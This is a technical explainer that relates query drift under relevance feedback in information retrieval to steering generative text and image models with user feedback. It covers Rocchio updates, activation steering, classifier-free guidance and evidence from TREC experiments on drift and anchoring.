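# What query drift in search teaches about steering generative models with live feedback

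## Relevance feedback, query drift and steering without retraining

Relevance feedback is a technique from information retrieval in which a person marks some search results as relevant or not relevant, and the search engine uses those marks to revise the query and search again. The technique dates from the mid-1960s. Its best-known weakness is query drift, in which the revision moves the search onto a topic the person did not ask for. In recent years developers have built similar feedback loops around generative text and image models. A user likes one picture and dislikes another, or tells a chatbot that its answer was too long, and the next output changes without any retraining of the model.

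Whether these loops go wrong in the way search did is still largely an open question. Search researchers have decades of measurements, but *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described relevance feedback for generative models as "rarely explored". The motive for using it is the same in both fields. *Relevance feedback and pseudo relevance feedback*, a page from a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook on information retrieval, points out that people find it hard to word a good query for a collection they do not know, but easy to judge a particular document. Similarly, people who want a picture can recognise the right one before they can describe it.

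### Queries and documents as vectors

A classical search engine represents each document as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The entry is zero if the document lacks the word and grows with the word's importance in the document. The same textbook, in *Queries as vectors*, treats the query as a very short document and so gives it a vector too. In its example, the vocabulary has three words and the query "jealous gossip" becomes (0, 0.707, 0.707). The first entry is zero because the query doesn't use that word, and the other two are equal weights, scaled so that the vector has length one.

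The engine then scores each document by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. With weights of this kind, the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have no words in common. *Wuthering Heights* scores 0.509, *Pride and Prejudice* 0.085 and *Sense and Sensibility* 0.074, and the engine lists them in that order. The arithmetic is the same for a real collection, which has tens of thousands of dimensions. A document can score well even if it lacks some of the query's words.

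Relevance feedback moves the query's vector. *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* (Salton and Buckley, 1990) works through one round using two words, "retrieval" and "information". A query for "retrieval of information" starts at (0.7, 0.3). One document, on information science, is at (0.2, 0.8), and another, on retrieval systems, is at (0.9, 0.1). The retrieval systems document matches the query better, with a cosine of 0.96 against 0.61. The user then marks the information science document as relevant, and the engine averages the query with that document, which moves the query to (0.45, 0.55). The information science document now scores 0.90 and the retrieval systems document 0.71, so one mark has reversed the ranking.

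In this example, the update keeps half of the old query. The general rule, called the Rocchio update, also moves the query away from documents marked as non-relevant and lets the designer choose how much weight each part gets. Salton and Buckley report from experience that the revised query should keep the original terms. The anchor is the part of an update rule that preserves the original request's influence on the query, however much feedback arrives.

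Many current search engines use vectors computed by a neural network, and the entries in these vectors no longer stand for single words. The same procedure still applies. One method covered in the survey *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025) blends the original query vector with a weighted average of the feedback documents' vectors, then searches again without retraining the network.

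### Explicit, implicit and pseudo-relevance feedback

The marks in Salton and Buckley's example are explicit feedback, because a person looks at a result and judges it. The textbook illustrates this with an image search for "bike". A user picks out four suitable pictures, and the second set of results is far more precise than the first.

Most people will not go to that trouble, so engines also collect implicit feedback, which they infer from behaviour such as clicks. *Indirect relevance feedback*, from the same textbook, describes this evidence as less reliable than explicit judgements but easy for a busy search engine to collect in bulk. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2017, first presented in 2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked searchers' eyes and compared their clicks with manual judgements of relevance. They concluded that clicks are informative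 but biased, so it is hard to treat a click as a judgement that the page is relevant.

In pseudo-relevance feedback, the engine runs the search, treats its own top few results as relevant, and revises the query without any user judgement. According to *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), this mostly works. The same page gives the standard example of a failure, a query about copper mines whose top documents all happen to concern mines in Chile. Because "Chile" is prominent in all of them, the update gives it a large weight, and the second search favours documents about Chile, including some that have little to do with copper or mining.

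A human judge might not have prevented this. The Chilean documents are about copper mines, so a conscientious user could mark all of them as relevant. The engine would then make the same update, because a mark applies to the whole document and doesn't indicate which feature made it relevant. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty with images. A user may choose one image for its composition and another for its colours, even if their compositions conflict.

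*LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026) defines drift as when the expanded query no longer represents the user's original intent. But intentions change. Someone who reads about Chilean mines may become curious about Chile, and the textbook counts following such an evolving need among the benefits of relevance feedback. Even a query that has moved far from its starting point has therefore not drifted unless the revision took it somewhere the user did not want to go.

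### Changing a model's outputs while its weights stay fixed

A generative model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and a large language model has billions of them. The model processes each request through a series of layers, combining it with the weights, and the intermediate results are called activations. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, and therefore the model's behaviour on every later request.

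*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with two methods that leave the weights alone: prompting, which changes the input, and steering, which changes the activations. The paper uses "steering" only for changes to activations. In-session steering is a broader term for any change to a model's outputs made during use, in response to a user's feedback, with the weights left fixed. The paper describes fine-tuning as hard to undo and the other two methods as easy to undo. If an added instruction does harm, deleting it restores the original model.

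Developers have found at least four ways to use the feedback. The closest to search is rewriting the prompt, which changes only the words the model receives. In HRFD, an image system by Wang and colleagues, the user marks pictures as liked or disliked. A vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input) sorts each picture's features into a fixed catalogue, and the system calculates which features separate the liked pictures from the disliked ones. It then writes a new prompt of 30 to 80 words. The user's opening text remains a hard constraint, which makes it an anchor in the sense used for search, while the inferred features are soft constraints.

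By default, chatbots instead leave the feedback in the context, the text that the model receives as input. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) explains that at every turn the model receives the developer's standing instructions, all the earlier messages and replies, and the new message. The input therefore contains both a correction and the faulty answer it was meant to replace. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that models in long dialogues reliably kept what they had already got right but struggled to take in new corrections and reason from them.

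The third route bypasses text and adds a steering vector to the activations. UPSHIFT, a method from Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, records a language model's activations during its first reply to a user and again during its reply after the user has asked for changes. It subtracts the first record from the second, averages these differences over the user's past sessions, and adds the average to the activations whenever the user asks something new:

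new activation = old activation + α × (average difference)

Here α sets the steering strength, and α = 0 leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Like the Rocchio update, this rule averages examples and moves a vector in the resulting direction. In search that vector represents the request, whereas in UPSHIFT the request stays in the prompt and the system adds the same direction whatever the new question is about.

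A fourth route, available in image models, is to guide generation directly with pictures the user liked and disliked. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023) makes two predictions at each step, one using data from the liked pictures and one using data from the disliked pictures. It then pushes the image toward what the user liked with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between two such predictions. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai and Hu, 2026) instead estimates from a user's past choices how much that person cares about each of 50 visual dimensions, and uses the resulting score to guide a frozen diffusion model. The score correctly predicts about 77% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing.

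How long feedback stays in effect depends more on what the surrounding software stores than on the route the feedback takes. A rewritten prompt may apply to only one reply. A correction in the context normally lasts until the conversation ends. A steering vector is small, and a developer can save and apply it in any later session, which is how UPSHIFT works.

Commercial chatbots also carry text forward. When OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024, the feature relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a newer system that works in the background to learn users' preferences from past chats. People can opt out for a single session by using a temporary chat, which creates no memories unless the user saves it but may draw on existing ones, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.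 The effects of an ordinary chat are harder to contain because deleting the conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A preference stated for one task can thus shape an unrelated answer months later, without any fine-tuning.

### Defining the suspected failures

Experience with search suggests that generative models may drift from the request, narrow toward extremes, or be manipulated by the person giving feedback. Criticizing a system for any of these failures is of little use until someone can measure it.

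A generative model drifts when feedback makes its outputs meet the user's request less well. To measure drift, a researcher can have judges score each round's outputs against the request, without seeing the feedback, and compare those scores with scores for outputs the same model produced without feedback. If the user's aim has changed along the way, the user has to restate the request first. Measuring only the distance moved is a poor substitute, because helpful and mistaken feedback can produce the same distance. In Salton and Buckley's example, the revised query has a cosine of 0.89 with the original whether the searcher wanted information science all along or marked the document by mistake.

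Narrowing is a fall in the variety of outputs as feedback accumulates. To measure variety within a batch of images, von Rütte and colleagues use CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. They average the cosine similarity over every pair of images and subtract the result from 1 to get a diversity score. If the six pairs in a batch of four images have an average similarity of 0.8, the diversity is 0.2. Some narrowing is useful, since a person who has settled on watercolours does not need to see more photographs. It becomes a failure when variety disappears in features the user never judged, or before the user has found what they wanted.

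The "extremes" part of the charge can be measured as overshoot, which is movement past what the user wanted, to outputs more extreme than any the user approved. It applies to features with a scale, such as the brightness of a picture or the length of an answer. If the brightest image a user approved was 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the system then produces images at 0.9, it has overshot by 0.2. Overshoot is a risk because people often want a particular level, but many update rules store only a direction. Wang and colleagues give an extreme case in which a user likes medium brightness, 0.5, and rejects both 0.1 and 0.9. The liked and disliked groups both average 0.5, so a rule that subtracts one average from the other gives zero, as if the user had no preference.

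Manipulation is more exactly called strategic feedback, meaning feedback that a person gives to change what the system will do later rather than to report a sincere judgement. The idea comes from research on recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that a person sees next. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models a naive user, who clicks on whatever they like, and a strategic user, who skips a comedy video they would enjoy because clicking on it would fill the feed with comedy. In that stylised example, the user and the platform both do better when the user is strategic, so the behaviour need not be hostile. An experimenter could measure the strategic part of a rating by asking the same person to rate the same item twice, once when they believe the rating will affect later outputs and once when they believe it will not, and taking the difference. *Measuring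 Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) cites growing evidence, mostly from surveys, that people do try to influence their future recommendations, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) notes that they act on "folk theories" of how the algorithm works, which may be wrong.

There are four kinds of evidence on these failures. Mathematical analysis can establish where an update rule leads if feedback follows a given pattern, but not whether real people's feedback follows it. Tests on search collections use human relevance judgements for fixed topics, so researchers can count how many searches a revision helped and how many it harmed. However, these tests don't capture changes in what a searcher wants, and a search engine can only return documents that already exist. Experiments on image and language models test generative systems directly, but often with simulated users. Wang and colleagues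 tested UPSHIFT on 40 users that a language model simulated from public LinkedIn profiles, and another model judged the results. Such results show that steering can satisfy a model's simulation of a person. When people do take part, the instructions may exclude the behaviour at issue. The 15 participants in the HRFD experiments, for example, had to keep their preferences stable throughout a session. Studies of people can reveal mistaken, changing and strategic feedback as it occurs, but much of this work concerns recommender feeds, where people choose among existing items and seldom tell the system in words what to change.

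## What the update formulas predict

Search engines, language models and image generators apply feedback in different ways, but three common update rules have nearly the same algebra. Each adds one vector and subtracts another. The algebra shows where drift, narrowing and overshoot could come from, and where a generator should behave differently from a search engine.

### The Rocchio update

The Rocchio update computes a new query, q′, from the query q and the documents the user has marked:

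q′ = αq + β(mean of relevant documents) − γ(mean of non-relevant documents)

The weight α sets how much the user's original query, q, counts in the updated one. β sets how strongly the update pulls the query toward the average relevant document, and γ sets how strongly it pushes the query away from the average non-relevant one. Cosine scoring ignores a vector's length, so only the ratios between the weights matter, and doubling all three leaves the ranking unchanged.

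In theory, the original query is unnecessary as an anchor. *Relevance Feedback and Query Expansion* (Cummins, 2017) defines the ideal query as the one with the largest gap between its similarity to the relevant documents and its similarity to the non-relevant ones. This query is the mean of the relevant documents minus the mean of the non-relevant ones, with no term for what the user typed. But computing it requires a full list of the relevant documents, and real users mark only a few, so the original query makes up for the unmarked ones.

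Cummins gives α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15 as reasonable values. If the user marks only relevant documents and the engine starts from the original query in every round, the original query has 1/1.75 of the total weight, or 57%. If the engine instead updates the latest query with the same weights, each round adds another 0.75 of feedback, and the original query's share falls to 31% after three rounds and 12% after ten.

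γ is smaller than β because, according to Cummins, positive feedback is much more valuable. Salton and Buckley tested this with α fixed at 1. Setting β to 0.75 and γ to 0.25 worked better than giving both 0.5, and also better than ignoring the non-relevant documents. The best method they tried subtracted just one non-relevant document, the highest-ranked. A likely reason is that relevant documents resemble one another, while non-relevant documents can be about anything, so their average doesn't describe anything in particular to avoid.

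Even a little repulsion can partly correct a misleading mark. In the copper mines example, suppose the user marks pages about Chilean mines as relevant and a page about Chilean wine as non-relevant, and "Chile" has the same weight in all of them. With Cummins's values, the relevant pages add 0.75 of that weight to the query and the wine page removes 0.15, so most of the added weight stays. If β equalled γ, the wine page would remove all of it.

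### Steering vectors and classifier-free guidance

The rule for steering a language model is shorter:

z′ = z + αv

This is UPSHIFT's rule in symbols, with z for the activation and v for the steering vector. Its α, the steering strength, is unrelated to the α in the Rocchio update. The repulsion is hidden inside v. In Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, an early version of the method, the researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract the second set of activations from the first. With many examples on each side, the rule becomes:

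z′ = z + α(mean of wanted activations) − α(mean of unwanted activations)

This is a Rocchio update with an anchor weight of 1 and with β equal to γ, the balance that did worse in Salton and Buckley's tests. Equal weights make sense for steering because the two sets of activations have much in common, and equal weights cancel the common part. The update keeps every difference between the two sets, wanted or not. In UPSHIFT, for instance, the unwanted set is the model's first replies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between a first reply and a later one may reflect a change of topic as well as a preference.

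Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for diffusion models, combines two predictions of the noise in an unfinished image:

e = e_u + s(e_c − e_u)

The model makes the prediction e_c with a condition, usually the user's prompt, and e_u without one. The scale s determines how far to go from e_u toward e_c. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the result is e_c, and above 1 the result goes past e_c.

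Because the formula starts from e_u, that term looks like the anchor. Rearranging it gives a different picture:

e = s × e_c − (s − 1) × e_u

When s is above 1, e_u has a negative sign, so it pushes the output away from itself. *VSF* (2025) describes the common practice of replacing e_u with a prediction made from a "negative prompt", a description of what the user does not want. FABRIC uses disliked images in e_u and adds liked images to the prompt in e_c. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023), which applies the method to language models, notes that the starting point, e_u, can be any representation one wants to move away from.

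| Role | Rocchio update | Steering vector | Guidance with s above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | αq | z, the activation for the current request | No separate term; the prompt acts through e_c |
| Attraction | β × mean of relevant documents | α × mean of wanted activations | s × e_c |
| Repulsion | γ × mean of non-relevant documents | α × mean of unwanted activations | (s − 1) × e_u |

Guidance thus has the weakest anchor of the three. When liked images share e_c with the prompt, no weight in the formula preserves the prompt's influence. Steering keeps the current request at full weight, but the vector can duplicate what the request already asks for. If past feedback has produced a vector for shorter answers and the user now asks for a single sentence, the vector adds an unnecessary push toward brevity.

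### A worked example with brightness

Suppose an image system starts at a brightness of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user wants 0.6. The user asks for a brighter picture, and the system adds 0.2 to the brightness of its latest output. If it keeps applying that correction, the next four images have brightnesses of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The second is right, and the fourth is too bright by 0.4. An attentive user would object at 0.8, so this kind of overshoot requires a correction that persists after the target is reached, as a saved memory or a stored vector might, and a user who doesn't notice or can't find what to undo.

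A more cautious system returns to the starting point each round and adds the average displacement of the images the user has liked. Suppose the starting point is 0.2, and the user likes an image at 0.4 in the first round and images at 0.6 in the second and third. The displacements are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the system moves to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.53, approaching 0.6 without passing it.

The start has no influence here, even though the system returns to it, because the 0.2 cancels out when the system adds the full average displacement, leaving exactly the average of the liked images. The request keeps some influence only if the system adds part of the displacement. If it adds three quarters, it moves to 0.35, 0.43 and 0.45, and it will never get past 0.5, however many more images the user approves at 0.6. The user could reach 0.6 only by approving images that are too bright, at about 0.73.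 A strong anchor to the request can therefore give people a reason to exaggerate their feedback.

This example also depends on variety within each batch. When the system is centred on 0.4, the user can like an image at 0.6 only if the batch contains one. Suppose instead that no image is more than 0.05 brighter than the centre of its batch, and the user always picks the brightest. After three rounds the system has reached only 0.29. If batches narrow early, the user can therefore get stuck far from the target, even though every piece of feedback was correct.

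Guidance can produce an image brighter than any the user liked. With liked images at 0.6, disliked images at 0.2 and s = 1.5, the result is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Darker disliked images make the result brighter, so with dislikes at 0 it would be 0.9. But feedback can correct the error. If the user rejects the image at 0.8, the average disliked brightness rises to 0.5 and the next result is 0.65.

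### Stored documents and generated ones

A search engine can return only items in its dataset, wherever the query lands, and the formulas leave out this protection. *Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing* (Claydon, Connor and Dearle, 2026) describes the basic task as finding the members of a dataset that lie closest to a query. If the brightest picture in a library is at 0.6, a query at 0.8 returns that picture, and the user never sees the overshoot. If the library also contains a picture at 0.9, the engine returns that one first because it is closer. The protection therefore depends on what the collection contains, not on what the user approved.

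Stored documents also preserve some variety, because a list of ten results has to contain ten different items, while a generator can produce ten nearly identical images. They do little to prevent drift, because a large collection has plenty of documents about Chile.

A generator has no such list, but it may not produce the image at 0.8, because the guidance formula applies to a prediction at each step of generation and the final image depends on all the steps together. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple case with two classes of data on separate intervals of a line. It proves that strong guidance toward one class pushes nearly all samples to the edge of that class farthest from the other. Suppose the training images that fit the liked condition have brightnesses between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with perfect predictions would then produce nearly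 all its images just below 0.7, which is still too bright for a user who wanted 0.6, but by less than the formula suggests.

Real models make errors, which remove the limit. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that an error of any size can carry samples outside the data if the guidance is strong enough. The unfinished sample swings past the edge of the data before coming back, and the model's predictions may be wrong out there. If the classes are bell curves, which have no edge, the samples keep moving outward as the guidance gets stronger.

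In *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, Peng and Ma (2026) found the same tendency in a related kind of generator. At every step, their model's prediction implies an estimate of the finished sample. In an example where the requested class lies at a distance of 1 from the centre of the data, the first estimate under guidance with a scale of 3 lies at a distance of 3. They cap the size of the estimate at a chosen multiple of its size at s = 1. In the brightness example, a cap of 1.1 would hold the result to 0.66. The cap works as an anchor, but if feedback has already changed e_c, it ties the output to the changed condition rather than the original request. *CFG++* (2024) avoids going past e_c by using scales between 0 and 1, which only blend the two predictions.

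Guidance also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans saw this in a toy example with three classes, where stronger guidance moved each class away from the others and squeezed most of it into a smaller region. How much variety is lost depends on the assumptions. In the two-interval case, variety tends toward zero. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a model in which the condition covers several clusters of images, and derived two partly offsetting effects. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster, which spreads the images out, but it also concentrates them around the image the model produces when the starting noise is zero. The concentration has a limit, and the researchers found both effects in large image models. Their result is the better guide to real systems, and it suggests a serious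 but incomplete loss of variety.

Overshoot and narrowing need separate measurements. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) points out that a shift in the average output does not prove that variety has collapsed.

One dimension is also a special case. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) compared guidance in 2 and 200 dimensions, using two bell-shaped clusters. In 2 dimensions the average overshot and the spread shrank, but neither happened in 200 dimensions under the same conditions. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) shows that samples crowd toward the edge only for classes on the outer surface of the data. Two classes on a line are both on that surface, but a class surrounded by others has no outer side to be pushed toward. If someone dislikes both dark and glaring pictures, the brightness they prefer lies between the two, so guidance should not overshoot in brightness for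 them.

Dislikes can affect images that are already far from the thing disliked. According to *ContrastiveCFG* (2024), the repulsion from a negative prompt grows as the image gets farther from the unwanted concept, when ideally it would shrink to zero. A picture that is already bright would then get a harder push away from darkness than one that is still dim.

### When a person does the judging

Most research on query drift concerns pseudo-relevance feedback, which has no human judge. Having a person judge the results removes only some of the errors.

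Wrong marks should be much rarer when a person judges the results than when an engine assumes the top ones are relevant. If four of the ten documents that an engine assumes to be relevant are off the subject, 40% of the attraction points the wrong way, and a person reading the results would reject most of those four. The rate at which pseudo-relevance feedback harms searches is therefore a poor estimate of how often steering by a person will fail. Salton and Buckley used human judgements of the first 15 results. One round of the Rocchio update with β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25 raised precision by about 70% on average across five collections, even though they counted only documents the searcher had not already seen. But a live user's judgements may be less consistent than those in test collections.

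The Chile problem should carry over fully, since honest marks can cause it too. The risk is greatest with few marks. If half of all documents about copper mines mention Chile, three marked at random will all mention it one time in eight, and ten will all mention it about one time in a thousand. Top-ranked results tend to resemble one another, so the real chances are higher. People rarely judge more than a few images or answers in a session, so steering a generator will often depend on only a few marks.

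Research on pseudo-relevance feedback is less useful for understanding dislikes, because the search engine moves the query toward results it assumes are relevant, and no user has rejected a result. Predictions about overshoot from dislikes therefore have to rest on the algebra of the update formulas and on tests of generative models.

A person can also notice that results are going wrong and stop, whereas an automatic loop continues. This advantage is lost if the interface counts silence as approval or has another model choose the best image for the user. The generator's results are then treated as good without the user having judged them, so the pseudo-relevance findings apply again.

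### Activations and prompts need not behave linearly

The brightness example assumes that equal steps have equal effects. For language models this is often false, and half a steering vector may not produce half the change. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B represents ordered concepts such as the days of the week. The activations for the seven days form a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Moving the activation around the loop changed the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next. Moving it in a straight line, as a steering vector does, made the answers jump between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle of the path unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day.

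A long step may also damage the model's general ability. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that activations normally stay close to a region the model learned in training, so a small shift adjusts behaviour while a large one leaves the region and causes this damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), stronger uniform steering made answers less coherent, which is evidence for this view. Overshoot in a language model may therefore result in bad writing rather than an exaggerated version of what the user wanted.

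The effect of prompts is not linear either. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave language models up to 128 examples of a persona's answers to yes-or-no questions, and also steered their activations toward the same persona. Both methods fit a model in which feedback adds to the log-odds of a behaviour, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Log-odds are the logarithm of a behaviour's probability divided by the probability of the alternative. If a behaviour starts at log-odds of −4, or 2%, and each piece of feedback adds 2, its probability rises to 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%. The first piece of feedback seems to do almost nothing, but the next two turn a rare behaviour into the usual one.

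A user who sees little effect from the first correction may well repeat it more forcefully just as the model nears the point where a small correction has a large effect. Because the effects of context and steering add in log-odds, a saved steering vector could also bring a model close to that point before the conversation begins. But the curve levels off at the top, so the probability of a behaviour, unlike the brightness in the first example, can't keep increasing by the same amount.

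### Four predictions

The formulas and their limits lead to four predictions that experiments can test:

1. Contaminated feedback shifts the subject. If the examples a user approves share a feature that the user never asked for, later outputs should contain more of it and fit the request less well. This should happen even when every judgement is honest, and it should be worse with few examples. Adding approved examples that lack the feature should reduce the shift.

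2. Variety falls as feedback accumulates. The prediction is strongest for guidance, where theory and tests on large models agree. It is weakest for steering vectors, because adding the same vector to two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged. Any narrowing under steering has to come from what later layers do with the shifted activations, or from a shift so large that the model stops working properly.

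3. Contrast with disliked examples causes overshoot. The overshoot should grow with the scale s and with the distance between liked and disliked examples. It should be small or absent when the system only averages liked examples, and when the dislikes lie on both sides of what the user wants.

4. Anchoring reduces all three failures but slows adaptation. A system with a strong anchor should stay closer to the request, but should take longer to follow a user whose aim has changed, and may stop short of the new aim altogether. The case for narrowing is the least certain. An anchor limits how far feedback can concentrate the outputs, but a developer who strengthens the prompt's influence by raising s would be using the very mechanism that reduces variety.

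## Tests on search collections: how often feedback drifts and what limits it

Search researchers have been testing two of these predictions for decades, that contaminated feedback shifts the subject and that an anchor limits the shift. Most of their experiments use pseudo-relevance feedback, but a few use only relevant documents, which is closer to feedback from a conscientious person.

### Measuring harm query by query

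A test collection has a fixed set of documents, a set of search topics, and a list of the documents that human assessors found relevant to each topic. Researchers can use these relevance judgements to compare the rankings for each topic with and without feedback. Many of the best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that began in 1992.

The usual score for a ranking is average precision. The researcher goes down the ranking and, at each relevant document, notes what fraction of the documents so far are relevant. The score is the average of these fractions over all the topic's relevant documents, counting zero for any the search missed. Suppose a topic has two relevant documents, and the original query ranks them first and fourth. The fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, so average precision is 0.75. If feedback moves the two documents to second and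 fifth place, the fractions become 1/2 and 2/5, and the score falls to 0.45.

Researchers usually report the mean over all topics, which can rise while many topics get worse. Suppose ten topics each start with a score of 0.20, and feedback raises seven of them by 0.06 and lowers three by 0.06. The mean rises 12%, to 0.224. The robustness index reflects the losses more directly. It is usually defined as the share of topics that improved minus the share that got worse, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It ignores the size of each change, so a small loss counts as much as a large one.

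A count of harmed topics can include queries that didn't drift. *LoL* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) points out that drift is only one reason a revised query may do worse than the original. Scores for single topics are also less reliable than averages, and Buckley argues in *Towards Good Evaluation of Individual Topics* that standard test collections are poorly suited to evaluating a system on one topic at a time. The share of topics harmed is still a useful estimate of how common harm is, but a loss on any one topic is weak evidence about that topic.

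### Losses behind an average gain

In *Improving Automatic Query Expansion* (1998), Mitra, Singhal and Buckley ran pseudo-relevance feedback on 199 queries. The average score rose, but about a third of the queries scored lower than they had without feedback.

One of their examples is a query about recycling tires, for which only 4 of the first 20 documents were relevant. An engine that treats all 20 as relevant takes 80% of its feedback from irrelevant documents. A document about recycling in general can match the query fairly well without discussing tires, and the words taken from it then help similar documents rank higher. A careful person would have rejected these 16 documents, unlike the misleading pages in the copper mines example.

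*Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) describes a larger study of what causes such failures. In the summer of 2003, seven research groups brought their search systems to a six-week workshop and ran them on the same 150 TREC topics, with and without pseudo-relevance feedback. Feedback improved every system's average performance by roughly 10 to 20%. The University of Massachusetts system, for example, went from a mean average precision of 0.196 to 0.235. But Harman and Buckley report that within any one system, feedback works very well on some topics and hurts others.

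The groups found no single setting that suited every system. Their usual settings ranged from 6 to 30 feedback documents and from 20 to several hundred added words. When they varied the number of documents, the best number differed by system but was usually between 10 and 20. It had no simple relationship with the length of the query or the number of relevant documents. In another experiment, the groups exchanged their top-ranked documents, and systems very often did better with feedback from another system's results than with their own. This is probably because a system's own top results repeat its ranking method's mistakes.

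The participants also analysed 45 topics by hand, spending 11 to 40 person-hours on each. They chose topics on which the systems scored below average and differed widely, so the sample doesn't measure how common failure is. The systems generally retrieved different documents, but their top results all missed the same aspect of the topic. An aspect is an idea that a relevant document must cover, such as tires in the query about recycling tires. In *Why current IR engines fail*, Buckley (2009) reports that the main cause of failure for a topic was almost always the same for every system.

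A different update formula alone is therefore unlikely to prevent most of the failures. If the top documents all neglect an aspect, they provide little information about it, and adding their words to the query gives the other aspects even more weight. The participants nevertheless concluded that existing techniques could improve results significantly for well over half of the 45 topics, provided that a system could identify which technique each topic needed.

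### Feedback from relevant documents only

One workshop experiment simulated a person who reads the top results and uses only the good ones. The researchers used the collection's relevance judgements to remove every non-relevant document from the examples before each round of feedback. Sabir Research's system scored 0.370, compared with 0.226 under its usual pseudo-relevance feedback, and the University of Waterloo's scored 0.316, compared with 0.228.

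These gains are larger than a user would notice, because the scores cover the whole collection, including the documents the system has just learned from. A revised query naturally ranks those documents higher, but the user has already seen them. Salton and Buckley avoided this problem by counting only new documents. Still, wrong examples clearly cause much of the damage in pseudo-relevance feedback, and a person who rejects them prevents that damage.

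Harman and Buckley report that certain relevant documents still clearly hurt every system that used them as feedback. They left open what those documents have in common. The documents may share a side topic, like Chile in the copper mines example, or they may be long and only partly about the search topic. This is direct evidence for the first prediction, that accurate judgements can make a search worse.

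Each additional relevant document also helped less after about the sixth. A person who marks a handful of results may therefore get most of the available gain, even though so few results are more likely to share a side topic.

### What repeated rounds do

Each round of feedback is based on the results of the last, so an early mistake can grow. Kurland, Lee and Domshlak (2005), in *Better than the Real Thing*, tested an extreme version of this. After the first search, they replaced the query with the documents it had found and used each one as a "pseudo-query" to search for more. They repeated this with the new results for up to five rounds.

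Without any protection against drift, the method they studied most closely worked best with few rounds. When they brought the original query back into the scoring, it worked best with more rounds, which found more relevant documents without a loss of precision. The most successful protection was also one of the simplest. After the last round, it scored each document with a weighted average:

final score = λ × (score from the last round) + (1 − λ) × (match with the original query)

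On three news collections, adding the original query's score after the last round of feedback raised mean average precision from 22.8% to 24.5%, from 28.5% to 30.3%, and from 21.6% to 23.0%. On the third collection, feedback without this step had done slightly worse than a plain search with the original query, which scored 21.7%. Adding the score after every round gave almost the same results as adding it only after the last.

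Another protection kept only the top-ranked documents after each round, without checking them against the original query. It did worse than no protection on all three collections, and on the third the score fell to 16.8%. Once a search has drifted, its top-ranked documents are the best matches for the wrong topic, so keeping only those documents does not correct the drift. The correction has to come from something the loop has not changed, such as the original query. Kurland and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise the scores they reported, so the smaller differences might not hold on new topics, but a drop of almost five percentage points is harder to explain that way.

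Repeated feedback does not always run out of control. *Iterative Search using Query Aspects* (Singh and Croft, 2016) notes that early experiments with several rounds of feedback, on small collections with human judgements, found no benefit. Singh and Croft's method collects words from the top results, adds each word separately to the query, and searches again with every expanded version. On all 250 topics tested, the process soon stopped finding new words, usually by the second or third level. The system then added the ten best words to the original query, which kept a weight of 0.8. Mean average precision reached 0.277, compared with 0.256 for a single round.

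The original query is present throughout this process, which probably helps explain the difference from unprotected pseudo-queries. Running out of new words doesn't prove that a search has stayed on topic, since the vocabulary can settle around the wrong subject. The better scores are the evidence that this mostly didn't happen here.

### Filtering the examples

Mitra, Singhal and Buckley tried to improve the set of feedback documents before using it. They applied Boolean filters, which specify words a document must contain, and statistics on which words tend to occur together. A filter for the query about recycling tires could require both "recycling" and "tires", which would exclude many documents about recycling in general. Such filters take little computation, but they can reject a relevant document that uses different words.

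A language model can judge the meaning instead. In *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Llama 3.1 8B classifies each top-ranked document as relevant to the query or not, and the engine computes its usual update from those labeled relevant. Every added word still comes from a real document, so the model can't introduce terms that the collection does not contain.

The filter improved mean average precision on all four collections in the study. On WT10G, a collection of web pages, the score rose from 0.159 to 0.172. A filter that used the human judgements reached 0.283, so the language model achieved only about a tenth of that improvement. MonoT5, a model trained specifically to judge relevance, did better than the language model as a filter on three of the four collections and scored 0.204 on WT10G.

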